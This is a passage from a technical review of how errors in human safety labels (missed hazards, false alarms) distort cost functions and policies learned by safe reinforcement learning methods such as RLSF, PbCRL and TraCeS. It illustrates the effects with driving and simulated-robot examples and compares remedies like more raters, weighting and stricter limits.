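Solving these two equations gives

L\*(unsafe) = [ (1 − f) × L(unsafe) − m × L(safe) ] / (1 − m − f)

L\*(safe) = [ (1 − m) × L(safe) − f × L(unsafe) ] / (1 − m − f)

With the example's error rates, the loss for an "unsafe" label is 1.27 × L(unsafe) − 0.27 × L(safe), and the loss for a "safe" label is 1.07 × L(safe) − 0.07 × L(unsafe). A truly unsafe segment is labelled "unsafe" 80% of the time and "safe" the other 20%, so on average the L(safe) terms cancel and the loss equals L(unsafe).

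The method requires m + f to be less than 1, so the rater must flag unsafe segments more often than safe ones. Dividing by 1 − m − f also makes training less stable, because it magnifies the variation between labels. In the example, the main term in the researchers' bound on the resulting sampling error grows by a factor of about 1.5, and offsetting that would take roughly 2.4 times as many labels.

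Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler method, which weights "unsafe" and "safe" labels differently. This amounts to moving the cut-off for classifying behaviour as unsafe. If a type of behaviour is truly unsafe half the time, the rater in the example will flag it 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5% of the time. A developer who wants to classify behaviour as unsafe when it is more likely to be unsafe than safe should therefore set the cut-off at 42.5% "unsafe" labels, not 50%.

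She will probably want to be more cautious about dangerous behaviour. If a 10% chance of danger is too much, the same calculation gives a cut-off of 12.5% of labels. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), by the same researchers, later extended these methods to measures of success other than accuracy.

Their 2013 experiments used standard datasets with labels flipped at random, not human errors, and the methods coped well even with high error rates. On one dataset, accuracy was 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% with 40% of labels flipped. Misstating the error rates usually did little harm either. A wrong false-alarm rate badly distorts the estimated share of unsafe segments, but a classifier only has to put each item on the correct side of a cut-off. Also, between 29% and 57% of the items in the six main test datasets were positive, compared with 2% in the driving example, so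 the results don't show that the methods are equally robust for rare hazards.

### More errors in close cases

The models so far treat a collision and a borderline near miss as equally easy to overlook. Logistic noise makes errors more common in close cases. For a comparison between segments A and B with total costs C(A) and C(B), it gives

P(rater calls A safer) = 1 / (1 + exp( −β × [C(B) − C(A)] ))

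This is the Bradley–Terry model with an added coefficient, β, which sets how reliably the rater picks the segment with the lower cost. At β = 0 she answers at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect accuracy. With β = 1, she is right 62% of the time when the costs differ by half a point and 98% of the time when they differ by four points.

A similar formula works for safe/unsafe labels if the rater compares each segment's cost with her own boundary, b:

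P(labelled unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp( −β × [C − b] ))

A strict rater has a low b, so she has fewer misses and more false alarms. A careless rater has a low β, so she has more of both.

This model can produce the overall error rates in the driving example. Let β be 1, and suppose 100 of the unsafe segments are half a point above the boundary and the other 100 are four points above it. The rater misses 38% of the borderline hazards and 2% of the obvious ones, or 20% overall. If about 900 of the safe segments are half a point below the boundary and the rest are four points below it, her false-alarm rate is about 5%.

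A majority vote now helps much less because three raters, even if their random errors are independent, make most of them on the same borderline segments. Only 36% of the segments that the majority flags are unsafe, compared with 72% when all segments of the same kind are equally difficult. But nearly all the extra false alarms are close calls, so a developer may mind them less than flags on ordinary driving.

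Researchers often choose β instead of measuring it. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) adjusted β until about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether fitting β to each person's answers would be better. In its main simulations, a simulated person answered questions about routes through a grid whose coloured cells carried different rewards. The person first answered five questions about each of four known reward functions. The researchers used those 20 answers to estimate β, then tried to infer an unknown reward function from five more.

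The fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the usual default of 1 when the answers were very noisy. The researchers also ran a study with real people, and fitting β helped them infer rewards even when people's errors were systematic and did not follow the logistic model.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater once mistakenly picks the more dangerous of two segments whose costs differ by two points. With β = 1, this mistake has a 12% probability, so the true cost function remains plausible. With β = 5, its probability is 0.005%, and the algorithm will favour almost any cost function that makes her answer correct. Christiano and colleagues limit this damage by assuming that some answers are random, which keeps the probability of any answer at 5% or more.

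To use the same calibration for safety, a developer could give raters an explicit rule, such as "a gap of less than one second is unsafe", and check their answers against sensor data. This would show how accurately they apply someone else's rule, but they might be less consistent when using their own judgment.

Comparisons alone can't determine β, because doubling it and halving every cost leaves each predicted answer unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore says that estimating β requires a known reward function. Adding the same constant to every segment's cost also changes nothing, so Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) fix the zero point and limit the size of the rewards before estimating anything in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Comparisons alone therefore can't set a safety threshold, because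 they fix neither the zero point nor the unit of cost.

Zhu and colleagues prove that once those are fixed, and if people follow the Bradley–Terry model, the estimation error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve their bound on it. But the result covers only features that differ between the compared items. If the two cars in every pair keep the same following distance, no number of comparisons will reveal the cost of tailgating.

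### Categories with boundaries between them

For ratings with several ordered categories, White and colleagues place boundaries along a scale from 0 to 1. They add up a segment's predicted reward and rescale it so that the worst segment in the data has R = 0 and the best has R = 1. If category i lies between the boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, then

P(rating i) is proportional to exp( −k × (R − Bᵢ) × (R − Bᵢ₊₁) )

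The exponent is positive when R is between the two boundaries and negative when it is outside them, so the most likely rating is the category that contains R. The parameter k sets how noisy the ratings are. With five equal categories and k = 30, a segment at the midpoint of the third category gets that rating 62% of the time and each neighbouring rating 19% of the time. A segment on the boundary between two categories gets each of those ratings about 46% of the time.

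With only two categories, the formula reduces to the logistic curve for safe/unsafe labels, with k in place of β. Researchers usually choose k, like β, rather than estimate it. Its meaning also depends on the data, because the scale runs from the worst segment to the best. If one crash doubles the range of rewards, the distance between any two other segments halves on this scale, and the same k describes a less reliable rater.

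The method sets the boundaries to match how often the rater uses each label. If a rater calls 30% of segments "bad", the lowest boundary goes where 30% of the predicted rewards fall below it. This adapts the model to strict and lenient raters without extra questions, but it treats false alarms as part of the rater's standard. The rater in the driving example flags 650 segments, so the boundary would put the worst 650 on the unsafe side. Even if the algorithm ranked every segment correctly, 450 of those 650 would be safe. A developer who knows the error rates could use the corrected estimate of 2% and put the boundary after the worst 200.

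Two later papers use the same kind of ratings. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the formula and its parameter k, while *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) replaces it with a loss based on ranking. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists differences between raters as a limitation and leaves methods for filtering out the resulting noise to future work.

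### An error table for each rater

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave each rater a separate set of error rates and showed how to estimate them when nobody knows the true answers. For safe/unsafe labels, these are a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, and for a scale with more categories, they form a table of how often the rater gives each answer for each true category.

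The method starts with a guess about which items are positive, often the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. Treat the current guesses as true and calculate each rater's error rates and the share of positive items.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is positive.

It stops when the numbers settle. For three raters with the error rates in the driving example, the second step gives these probabilities:

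| Raters who flag the segment | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 99% |

A majority vote would treat two flags and three flags alike, although a segment with two flags is almost as likely to be safe as unsafe. The model's result can also differ from the majority vote. If the third rater is careful, with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and doesn't flag the segment, the probability that it is unsafe drops from 52% to 21%.

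Dawid and Skene tried their method on five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. This meant estimating 60 error rates, 12 for each doctor. Walter and Irwig warn that so many estimates are likely to be unstable except in very large samples.

They fitted a smaller model of the same kind to real judgments of a rare finding, thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Three experienced readers had looked for it in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition.

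| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Miss rate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Miss rate if the majority is always right | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

The readers appear more accurate when the majority is treated as the truth than they do under the model. If only one of them spots a real case, the majority calls the man healthy, so the two who missed it are counted as correct. Even with more than 5,000 readings, the standard errors of the miss rates were between 11 and 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition. The 200 unsafe segments in the driving example would not allow very precise estimates either.

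Dawid and Skene's model assumes that all unsafe items are equally hard to recognise. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares this model with GLAD, which gives each item a difficulty and each rater a single level of ability. But GLAD assumes that a rater is equally likely to mislabel safe and unsafe items of the same difficulty, which would not suit the X-ray readers, whose miss rates were at least ten times their false-alarm rates.

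Both models assume that each item has one correct label, so a rater with a different standard looks inaccurate. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts people into a few groups and learns a separate reward function for each. Users label segments good or bad, and the chance of a "good" label is a logistic function of the segment's average predicted reward. The algorithm alternates between assigning each user to the group that best explains her labels and refitting each group's reward function. Every user also has a small influence on the other groups, to stop small groups from fitting their own noise.

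Kim and colleagues tested this method only on simulated users of simulated robots, where it sorted users more accurately than the alternatives, even with few and noisy labels. But we can't tell from the labels whether a small group has a legitimate standard or a shared misunderstanding, like that of the DICES raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's.

### When the error rates can't be identified

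Repeated labels from one rater are not always enough to separate misses from false alarms. If the rater in the driving example labels every segment twice with independent errors, she will flag about 153 segments both times, 995 once and 8,852 never. At least three explanations fit those counts exactly:

| Share truly unsafe | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 2.0% | 20% | 5.0% |
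| 27.7% | 76.5% | 0% |

The policy could therefore be fairly safe and the rater too quick to see danger, or the policy could be very dangerous and the rater could be missing most hazards. Rating more segments would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same proportions.

Walter and Irwig explain the problem by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent counts in the data. The table makes this comparison for several ways of collecting safe/unsafe labels, assuming that errors are independent given the true answer.

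| Labels for each segment | Unknowns | Independent counts | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 3 | 1 | No |
| One rater, twice | 3 | 2 | No |
| One rater, three times | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Two raters | 5 | 3 | No |
| Two raters, with two sets of segments | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Three raters | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Four raters | 9 | 15 | Yes |

Two raters and two sets of segments are enough to estimate the raters' error rates only if the share of unsafe segments differs between the sets and each rater's error rates stay the same. A developer might want to use segments from before and after training as the two sets. But if raters become stricter or more lenient as hazards become rare, their error rates will differ between the sets.

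Even with enough counts, the model fits the labels equally well if "safe" and "unsafe" are swapped throughout, so the developer also has to assume that raters do better than chance. Verified segments remove this ambiguity and make smaller panels usable. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two raters, both AI models, and started the Dawid–Skene procedure from 400 labels that people had checked.

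Independence is the harder assumption to justify. Walter and Irwig warn that if raters share errors, the model will underestimate their error rates. When fitted to the labels of the three raters with partly shared errors in the driving example, the model estimates a miss rate of 5%, a false-alarm rate of 3% and a 3.7% share of unsafe segments, while the true figures are 20%, 5% and 2%. It counts as unsafe most of the safe segments that alarm everyone, and it counts the hidden hazards as safe.

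With three raters, this wrong answer fits the data perfectly. Four raters leave six degrees of freedom for testing whether errors are independent, although Walter and Irwig caution that such a test may often miss a problem. Working conditions, as well as the clips, could cause shared errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that these conditions change raters' states and distort many people's labels in the same way. Verified segments from the same sessions would help reveal this distortion, unlike a larger panel working under the same conditions.

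### Simulated raters with human flaws

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, created a benchmark whose simulated raters make several kinds of error when comparing segments. For each pair, the program follows these steps:

1. Skip the pair if the total reward of both segments is below a set level.
2. Call it a tie if the two totals are nearly equal.
3. Otherwise choose a segment using the logistic formula, with a weight of γ^(H − t) on the reward at step t of an H-step segment.
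4. Reverse the choice with probability ε.

The benchmark turns on one flaw at a time:

| Simulated rater | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always picks the segment with more reward |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Makes more errors in close cases |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Minimum reward | Refuses to compare two poor segments |
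| Equal | Minimum difference | Calls close cases a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to recent moments |

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a real person may not match any single flaw, and note that other researchers can combine them. The settings are also hard to compare with human error rates. With β = 1, the stochastic rater is wrong 27% of the time when the rewards differ by one unit and 0.7% of the time when they differ by five, so the error rate depends on each task's reward units. The "mistake" rater is as likely to confuse a crash with an uneventful drive as to confuse two similar near misses. A rater who reversed 10% of safe/unsafe labels, regardless of how clear each case was, would flag 1,160 segments in the driving example, and only 16% of them would be unsafe.

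The myopic rater is an extreme case of the finding that endings can affect ratings. In a 50-step segment, the last seven steps carry more than half of the weight, and a near miss halfway through counts for only about 7% as much as one at the end. People's overall ratings also depend on the most intense moment, to which this formula gives no extra weight. All six raters are equally strict, and their standards stay the same during training.

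Skipping needs particular care with safety labels. If reward is the negative of cost, the program skips pairs in which both segments are dangerous, and the algorithm could have learned from those pairs to tell a minor hazard from a severe one.

B-Pref's simulated raters have become a common test. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy comparisons, uses them, and Kim and colleagues adapted them to good/bad labels. An algorithm that does well on them can cope with the errors B-Pref's designers chose. To find out whether it can also cope with people's errors, researchers would have to fit the simulated raters' settings to repeated human answers.

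## What noisy labels do to learned costs and policies

Some rating errors will remain in the training data despite every precaution. Many cancel out when an algorithm pools thousands of labels. Others become part of the learned cost function, and a policy trained on that function can make the car act on a rater's occasional mistake during every trip.

### Which errors average out

RLSF copies a segment's label to every step in it, then assigns a state-action pair a cost of 1 if more than half of its labels are "unsafe". Chirra and colleagues analysed this majority rule for labels without errors. Suppose instead that the rater misses a share m of unsafe segments and flags a share f of safe ones, and that these errors are independent.

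Take a harmless state, such as signalling to pull out, and let q be the share of its appearances that fall in truly unsafe segments. The rater flags those segments with probability 1 − m and the others with probability f, so

P(safe state gets an "unsafe" label) = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f

An unsafe state makes every segment that contains it unsafe, so for that state q is 1 and the formula shrinks to

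P(unsafe state gets an "unsafe" label) = 1 − m

| What the car is doing | q | m | f | Share of "unsafe" labels | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Signalling | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeping its lane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutting in too closely | 1 | 0.1 | any | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Tailgating, which the rater often misses | 1 | 0.6 | any | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

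False alarms do most harm to behaviour that already occurs close to danger. Signalling is classed as unsafe once the false-alarm rate f passes 23%, while lane keeping is still classed as safe at rates up to 46%. Misses can help a harmless state. With q = 0.55, perfect labels would give it a cost of 1, but a 10% miss rate lowers its share of "unsafe" labels to 0.495 and its cost to 0.

More data reduces the scatter around these shares but doesn't change the shares themselves. If the rater misses a hazard 30% of the time, the majority of five labels is wrong in 16% of cases, and the majority of 25 labels in only 2%. For tailgating, which she misses 60% of the time, the same increase in labels raises the chance of a wrong majority from 68% to 85%.

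A rater's overall miss rate can hide a type of hazard that she usually misses. If she misses 60% of one type that makes up a fifth of all hazards, and 10% of the rest, her overall miss rate is 20%, which sounds tolerable. With enough data, the algorithm learns to treat that type as entirely safe, although it learns all the other hazards correctly.

The published guarantee for RLSF, that a policy within the threshold on learned cost is also within it on true cost, depends on truthful labels for this reason. When labels are truthful, an unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe, so its vote is unanimous. Once the rater can be wrong,

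learned cost − true cost = visits to safe states marked unsafe − visits to unsafe states marked safe

If the labels are correct, the last term is zero, so the difference can't be negative. False alarms only increase the term before it, which sacrifices reward unnecessarily, but the guarantee still holds. With unlimited data, the guarantee would also hold despite misses, provided the rater catches every kind of hazard more than half the time. If she usually misses even one kind, the guarantee no longer holds, and there is no way to tell from the labels alone which kind she misses.

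### The right order and the wrong average

Li and colleagues found that cost functions trained with the Bradley–Terry model can also underestimate costs even when every label is correct. The training teaches the cost function which episodes are worse than others, but the safety limit applies to the average cost. Two sets of costs can rank episodes in the same order and have very different averages.

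True costs often have a heavy tail, meaning that a few episodes are far worse than the rest, because a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to get into trouble again moments later. The labels contain little information about how long that tail is. A rater answers "unsafe" whether the cost is slightly or vastly over the limit, and in the Bradley–Terry model a cost difference of 5 between two episodes already gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%. Increasing the difference to 50 raises that probability by less than one percentage point, so training creates almost no pressure to learn the larger difference.

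Ten invented episodes show the consequence. Eight are safe and two are unsafe, and learned costs put the safety limit at 0.

| | Eight safe episodes | Two unsafe episodes | Average | Limit | Verdict on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 4, 6, 8, … 18 | 60 and 110 | 25.8 | 20 | Too dangerous |
| Learned cost | −0.8, −0.7, … −0.1 | 1 and 2 | −0.06 | 0 | Acceptable |
| Learned cost with unsafe episodes raised by 1 | −0.8, −0.7, … −0.1 | 2 and 3 | 0.14 | 0 | Too dangerous |

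The learned costs in the middle row rank and classify all ten episodes correctly, yet a policy that is acceptable under them exceeds the limit by more than a quarter.

Li and colleagues' method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), does roughly what the last row does. It changes the loss for an episode labelled unsafe from −log σ(Ĉ) to

−log σ(Ĉ − δ)

where Ĉ is the episode's learned cost, σ is the logistic function and δ is the width of a "dead zone" above the limit. An unsafe episode now has to clear δ, rather than 0, before the loss becomes small. At a learned cost of 0.5, a dead zone of 1 strengthens the upward push on the cost from 0.38 to 0.62. The paper proves that, from the same starting point, this gives each unsafe episode a higher learned cost at every step of training. A second new term in the loss rewards the cost function for spreading its values out,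 which made training reach the safety limit sooner.

The researchers tested PbCRL with 20,000 scripted labels per task. In three of the tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a goal, push a box or press buttons without hitting obstacles.

| Task | Limit on true cost | Bradley–Terry: learned cost (limit 0) | Bradley–Terry: true cost | PbCRL: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 0.12 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
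| Push | 35 | 1.62 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | −0.51 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

In the button task, the ordinary Bradley–Terry cost function was more accurate than PbCRL's (82% against 80%), but its policy still exceeded the limit by 27%. A developer who judges cost functions only by how accurately they predict labels could therefore choose the more dangerous one. PbCRL's extra safety came with 4% less reward than the ordinary model in the goal task and 22% less in the pushing task.

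The dead zone raises the average without reflecting how bad the worst episodes are, so its width matters a great deal. With δ = 2 instead of 1, the pushing robot's true cost fell to 30.9, well inside the limit, but the robot lost another 8% of its reward. A developer without the true costs couldn't tell which width was right. PbCRL starts with a fixed δ and later adjusts it until the cost function classifies the same share of episodes as unsafe as the raters do, so the raters' errors affect the width. If 30% of episodes are unsafe and raters miss a fifth of those, they flag 24%, and the algorithm will shrink the dead zone of a cost function that correctly put the share at 30%.

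### Why policies end up where the cost function is wrong

A flawed cost function can appear very accurate on a sample of ordinary driving. Suppose a car can overtake in 100 ways, and the ten that save the most time are dangerous. If the cost function penalises nine of these and none of the safe ones, it is right about 99 of the 100. A car that chose at random would use the overlooked manoeuvre in 1% of its overtakes, but a car trained to save time without incurring learned cost would use it every time, because it is the fastest one without a penalty.

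The same search magnifies errors that have no overall bias. Suppose ten manoeuvres are equally fast and each has a true cost of 5, but the learned costs contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The policy picks the manoeuvre with the lowest learned cost, which averages about 3.5. Overestimates don't offset this, because the policy avoids manoeuvres that look more dangerous than they are.

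The usual training method leaves no margin for such errors. Because it reduces the weight on cost as soon as the policy is under the limit, training tends to end right at the limit. Any underestimate of the cost then puts the policy over the true limit by the same amount, as happened with the Bradley–Terry policies in the obstacle tasks.

Collecting new labels during training helps because the new clips show the manoeuvre the policy uses most. Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with a version that trained its cost function on old episodes and never updated it. Without updates, the true cost exceeded the limit in both the goal task (22.7) and the pushing task (37.5), while the full method stayed within it. The full method also readjusted its dead zone, so new labels may not explain all of the improvement. New labels also correct only errors that raters don't repeat. If raters usually miss tailgating,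 a policy that tailgates more will collect more labels that mark it as safe.

### TraCeS: a cost for each step from a verdict on the whole

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) consider a developer who knows neither the cost function nor the limit, and has only a rater's verdict on whether an episode stayed acceptable. They assume that once an episode has become unacceptable, nothing the car does later can make it acceptable again.

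Their estimator is a neural network that reads an episode in order, keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to any step is the estimated probability that the episode is still acceptable at that point. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so that costs add up where probabilities multiply:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Whole episode |
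|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Cost | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.03 | 1.26 |

Nearly all the cost goes to step 3, where the estimated probability dropped. RLSF avoids fitting a product of this kind because it shrinks toward zero over long segments. TraCeS fits the product by adding logarithms and capping each step's cost at 7. It can also use verdicts from partway through an episode. If an episode was acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the violation must lie between those steps.

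The developer chooses how often the policy's episodes should be acceptable, usually 90%, instead of setting a cost threshold. The algorithm turns this into a limit of −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105 on the average total cost. This limit is stricter than requiring an average 90% chance of being acceptable. Nine episodes with a 99% chance and one with a 10% chance average just over 90%, but their average cost is 0.24, more than twice the limit.

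Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with scripted labels. The script labelled an episode unacceptable once its true cost passed 25, a limit TraCeS was not given. The average true cost of the trained policies was below 25 in all 12 tasks, even with only 1,000 labelled episodes per run. Using fewer labels did reduce reward, by about 25% for a two-legged walker. RLSF, which was given the limit and tends to err towards caution, had an average true cost of 33.8 in one task with a car-like robot. Its runs there varied widely, but correct labels evidently weren't enough to keep all of them safe.

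A labelled episode in these tests usually contained many labels. In the longer tasks, the script added a label every 20 steps, or up to 50 in an episode of 1,000 steps. When each of 5,000 episodes had only one label, given at the end, the learned policies exceeded the cost limit in two of four tasks, with average costs of 50.8 and 26.6. A person could supply the extra labels with fairly little effort by stopping the video when the episode becomes unacceptable, since every later label follows from that one. But the script kept an exact count of violations, which few people could do while watching a robot run.

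### Tests with wrong labels

Low and colleagues also flipped a share of the labels at random, in both directions. Each run used 1,000 labelled episodes. The table gives the true cost averaged over eight runs, and the limit is again 25.

| Simulated robot | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
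| AntRun (four legs, between boundaries) | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun (wheeled, between boundaries) | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Hopper's cost was 36% over the limit when only 5% of labels were wrong, so the paper's description of cost as staying near or below the limit in all four tasks up to 10% noise is too favourable for Hopper. At 20% noise, three of the four robots exceeded the limit.

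Individual runs can also exceed the cost limit when the average doesn't. At 20% noise, Ant's average cost was 17.2, under the limit of 25, but the standard deviation across its eight runs was 18.9. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that large means at least one run exceeded the limit. For Hopper, the standard deviation grew from 4.7 without errors to 55.2. A developer usually deploys only one policy, so this variation between runs may matter more than the change in the average.

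Reward also fell. At 20% noise, the AntRun policy earned 37% less reward and was no safer. Low and colleagues attribute the loss to the average-cost limit, which becomes stricter when the estimator's predictions vary more. There is probably a simpler cause too. When a fifth of labels are wrong, raters accept even a perfectly safe policy only 80% of the time, and an estimator that fits those labels well will learn this rate. No policy can then reach the required 90%, so training keeps adding weight to cost.

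Random flips are also easier to handle than recurring errors. The script could label an episode unacceptable at step 40 and acceptable again at step 60. The estimator's design rules out that sequence, so part of the noise cancels. A person who overlooks a near miss at step 40 will normally still be unaware of it at step 60. This experiment did not include errors that recur whenever the same hazard appears, which more data can't remove.

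Li and colleagues flipped up to 30% of preference labels and measured the distance between the distributions of learned and true costs. In the goal task, PbCRL's distance rose from 16.8 without noise to 36.8 with 10% of labels flipped and 82.8 with 30%. The distance at 10% is close to the 42.7 of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with perfect labels, and that model's policy exceeded the cost limit by a third. Li and colleagues did not report the true costs of policies trained on the noisy labels. The distance is an uncertain substitute, because in a driving task with a blocked road, the two methods had almost the same distance without noise (5.9 and 6.0), yet only the Bradley–Terry policy exceeded the limit.

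*OSIL* (2026) learns a cost function from episodes that someone has marked as undesirable, and it remained robust when some of those episodes were not dangerous. This result covers false alarms but not unmarked hazards, which are a more serious problem for safety.

Tests with real raters are rare and small. In one by Low and colleagues, a single annotator watched a simulated two-legged robot, HalfCheetah, and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. Each method learned from 100 labelled episodes in each of three runs, and the annotator then judged ten new episodes per run without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed up in 20 of 30 episodes with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with a simpler method. The gap between 20 and 15 could easily be due to chance. A fall is also one of the most obvious hazards a person could label, and the researchers had switched off the reward for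 running, so the policy could not earn more reward by exploiting a mistake.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) also used some real human feedback. Its method, PreSa, skips the cost function and trains a policy directly on safe/unsafe labels and comparisons of how well segments did the task. The paper reports that in simulated driving with labels from people, PreSa completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than a version of Safe RLHF adapted for control. PreSa has no learned cost to underestimate, but a hazard that raters label safe still enters training as an example of safe driving.

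### What each remedy costs

A developer can pay for more raters, have clips relabelled, give more weight to "unsafe" labels or tighten the safety limit. The next table applies these remedies to the tailgating that a single rater misses 60% of the time, using RLSF's majority rule and assuming raters' errors are independent.

| Remedy | Effect on tailgating | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Many more clips with one label each | Still learned as safe | More labelling |
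| Majority of three raters | Missed 65% of the time, still learned as safe | Three times the labelling |
| "Unsafe" if any of three raters objects | Missed 22% of the time, learned as unsafe | Three times the labelling, and false alarms rise from 5% to 14% |
| Each "unsafe" label counts double | Learned as unsafe | Signalling is also learned as unsafe |
| Stricter safety limit | Still learned as safe | Less reward |

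Adding raters and taking a majority vote makes a hazard that most people overlook slightly harder to detect, because the vote reinforces the majority's mistake. Labelling a clip unsafe if any rater objects works much better for these hazards but produces more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 10% of safe clips instead of 5%, three of them together flag 27%, and signalling becomes "unsafe" too. When errors do average out across raters, labelling new clips is often more useful than adding raters to the same clip. An algorithm that pools labels across clips gains about as much from one label on each of three new clips as from three labels on the same clip, and the new clips cover more situations. Several raters per clip make most sense for rare hazards, because there are few clips of them to label.

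**Relabelling.** Rechecking only the segments that a rater has flagged takes the least extra labelling. The rater with a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flagged 650 of 10,000 segments, 160 of them correctly. If a second person with the same error rates reviews those 650 and both must agree, 128 true hazards and about 25 false alarms remain. This adds 6.5% more labelling and removes 95% of the false alarms, but it also discards 32 hazards that the first rater caught and doesn't recover the 40 she missed.

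Finding those 40 among the 9,350 segments labelled safe would require a search. Low and colleagues request labels for the episodes whose estimated cost is most uncertain. With 1,000 labelled episodes, Hopper's true cost was 18.0 with this method and 31.1 with random selection. In most other tasks, both methods kept the cost within the limit. The study's script labelled uncertain episodes as reliably as any others, but people make more mistakes in close cases, so the method may help less with human raters. It will also miss hazards that the estimator rates as safe with high confidence. To help catch these, a developer could review behaviour that has become much more common since the last round of training, because a policy that benefits from an error will keep repeating the same behaviour.

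Another way to divide the budget is to buy many cheap labels for training and a few careful ones for checking. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use comparisons of short clips to score recorded episodes for safety, then train a policy to imitate the highest-scoring ones. They also collect 200 yes-or-no labels on whether an episode went over its cost limit. Using these labels, a statistical test looks for a score cut-off at which no more than 25% of the kept episodes are unsafe, with at most a 10% chance of certifying a worse selection. If no cut-off passes, the procedure certifies nothing.

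Bad comparisons can make the procedure more likely to refuse a certificate, but they don't invalidate one it issues, because the test is valid for any score. The 200 labels, however, must be correct. In the experiments, they came from the benchmark's own cost function. If human raters supplied them and missed 20% of unsafe episodes, a selection certified as at most 25% unsafe could be 31% unsafe. It therefore makes sense to pay several careful raters to label these episodes. The procedure issued a certificate in four of 15 simulated tasks, although the policies stayed within the cost limit in 12. The certificate covers the episodes used for training, and doesn't guarantee how the policy itself will behave.

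One way to catch more of the hazards that raters miss is to count each "unsafe" label w times, which changes RLSF's rule from "more than half the labels" to "more than 1/(1 + w) of the labels". With w = 2, the cut-off falls to a third. That puts tailgating, with 40% "unsafe" labels, above the cut-off, but also signalling, with 36%. If raters miss a hazard 80% of the time, w must exceed 4 to catch it. If they miss other hazards 10% of the time, the algorithm would then also classify as unsafe any harmless state that appears in unsafe segments more than about 22% of the time. Shorter segments reduce this side effect. PreSa's loss includes similar weights, set separately for safe and unsafe segments according to how many of each the data contain. Weighting is easy to overuse because it needs no extra labels.

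**A stricter limit** works when learned costs are too low by a similar proportion everywhere. In the goal task, the Bradley–Terry policy's true cost was 27 when the limit was 20, so a developer who knew that could have aimed for about 15. Li and colleagues tried targets of 18, 15 and 10. True cost fell, but the trade-off between safety and reward was worse than with the dead zone. They also point out that when the limit exists only in the raters' labels, developers have no number to lower. A stricter limit does nothing to prevent a hazard with a learned cost of zero, and may make it more common, because training under a tighter limit favours hazards that don't count towards it over those that do.

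Stricter cost limits reduce performance far more in some tasks than in others. Li and colleagues report results for policies trained on the true costs under different limits, so label noise doesn't affect the comparison.

| Task | Looser limit | Reward | Stricter limit | Reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, with a speed limit | 20 | 2,803 | 5 | 2,619 | 7% |
| Push, with obstacles | 35 | 4.77 | 20 | 1.81 | 62% |
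| Button, with moving obstacles | 40 | 8.96 | 20 | 2.62 | 71% |

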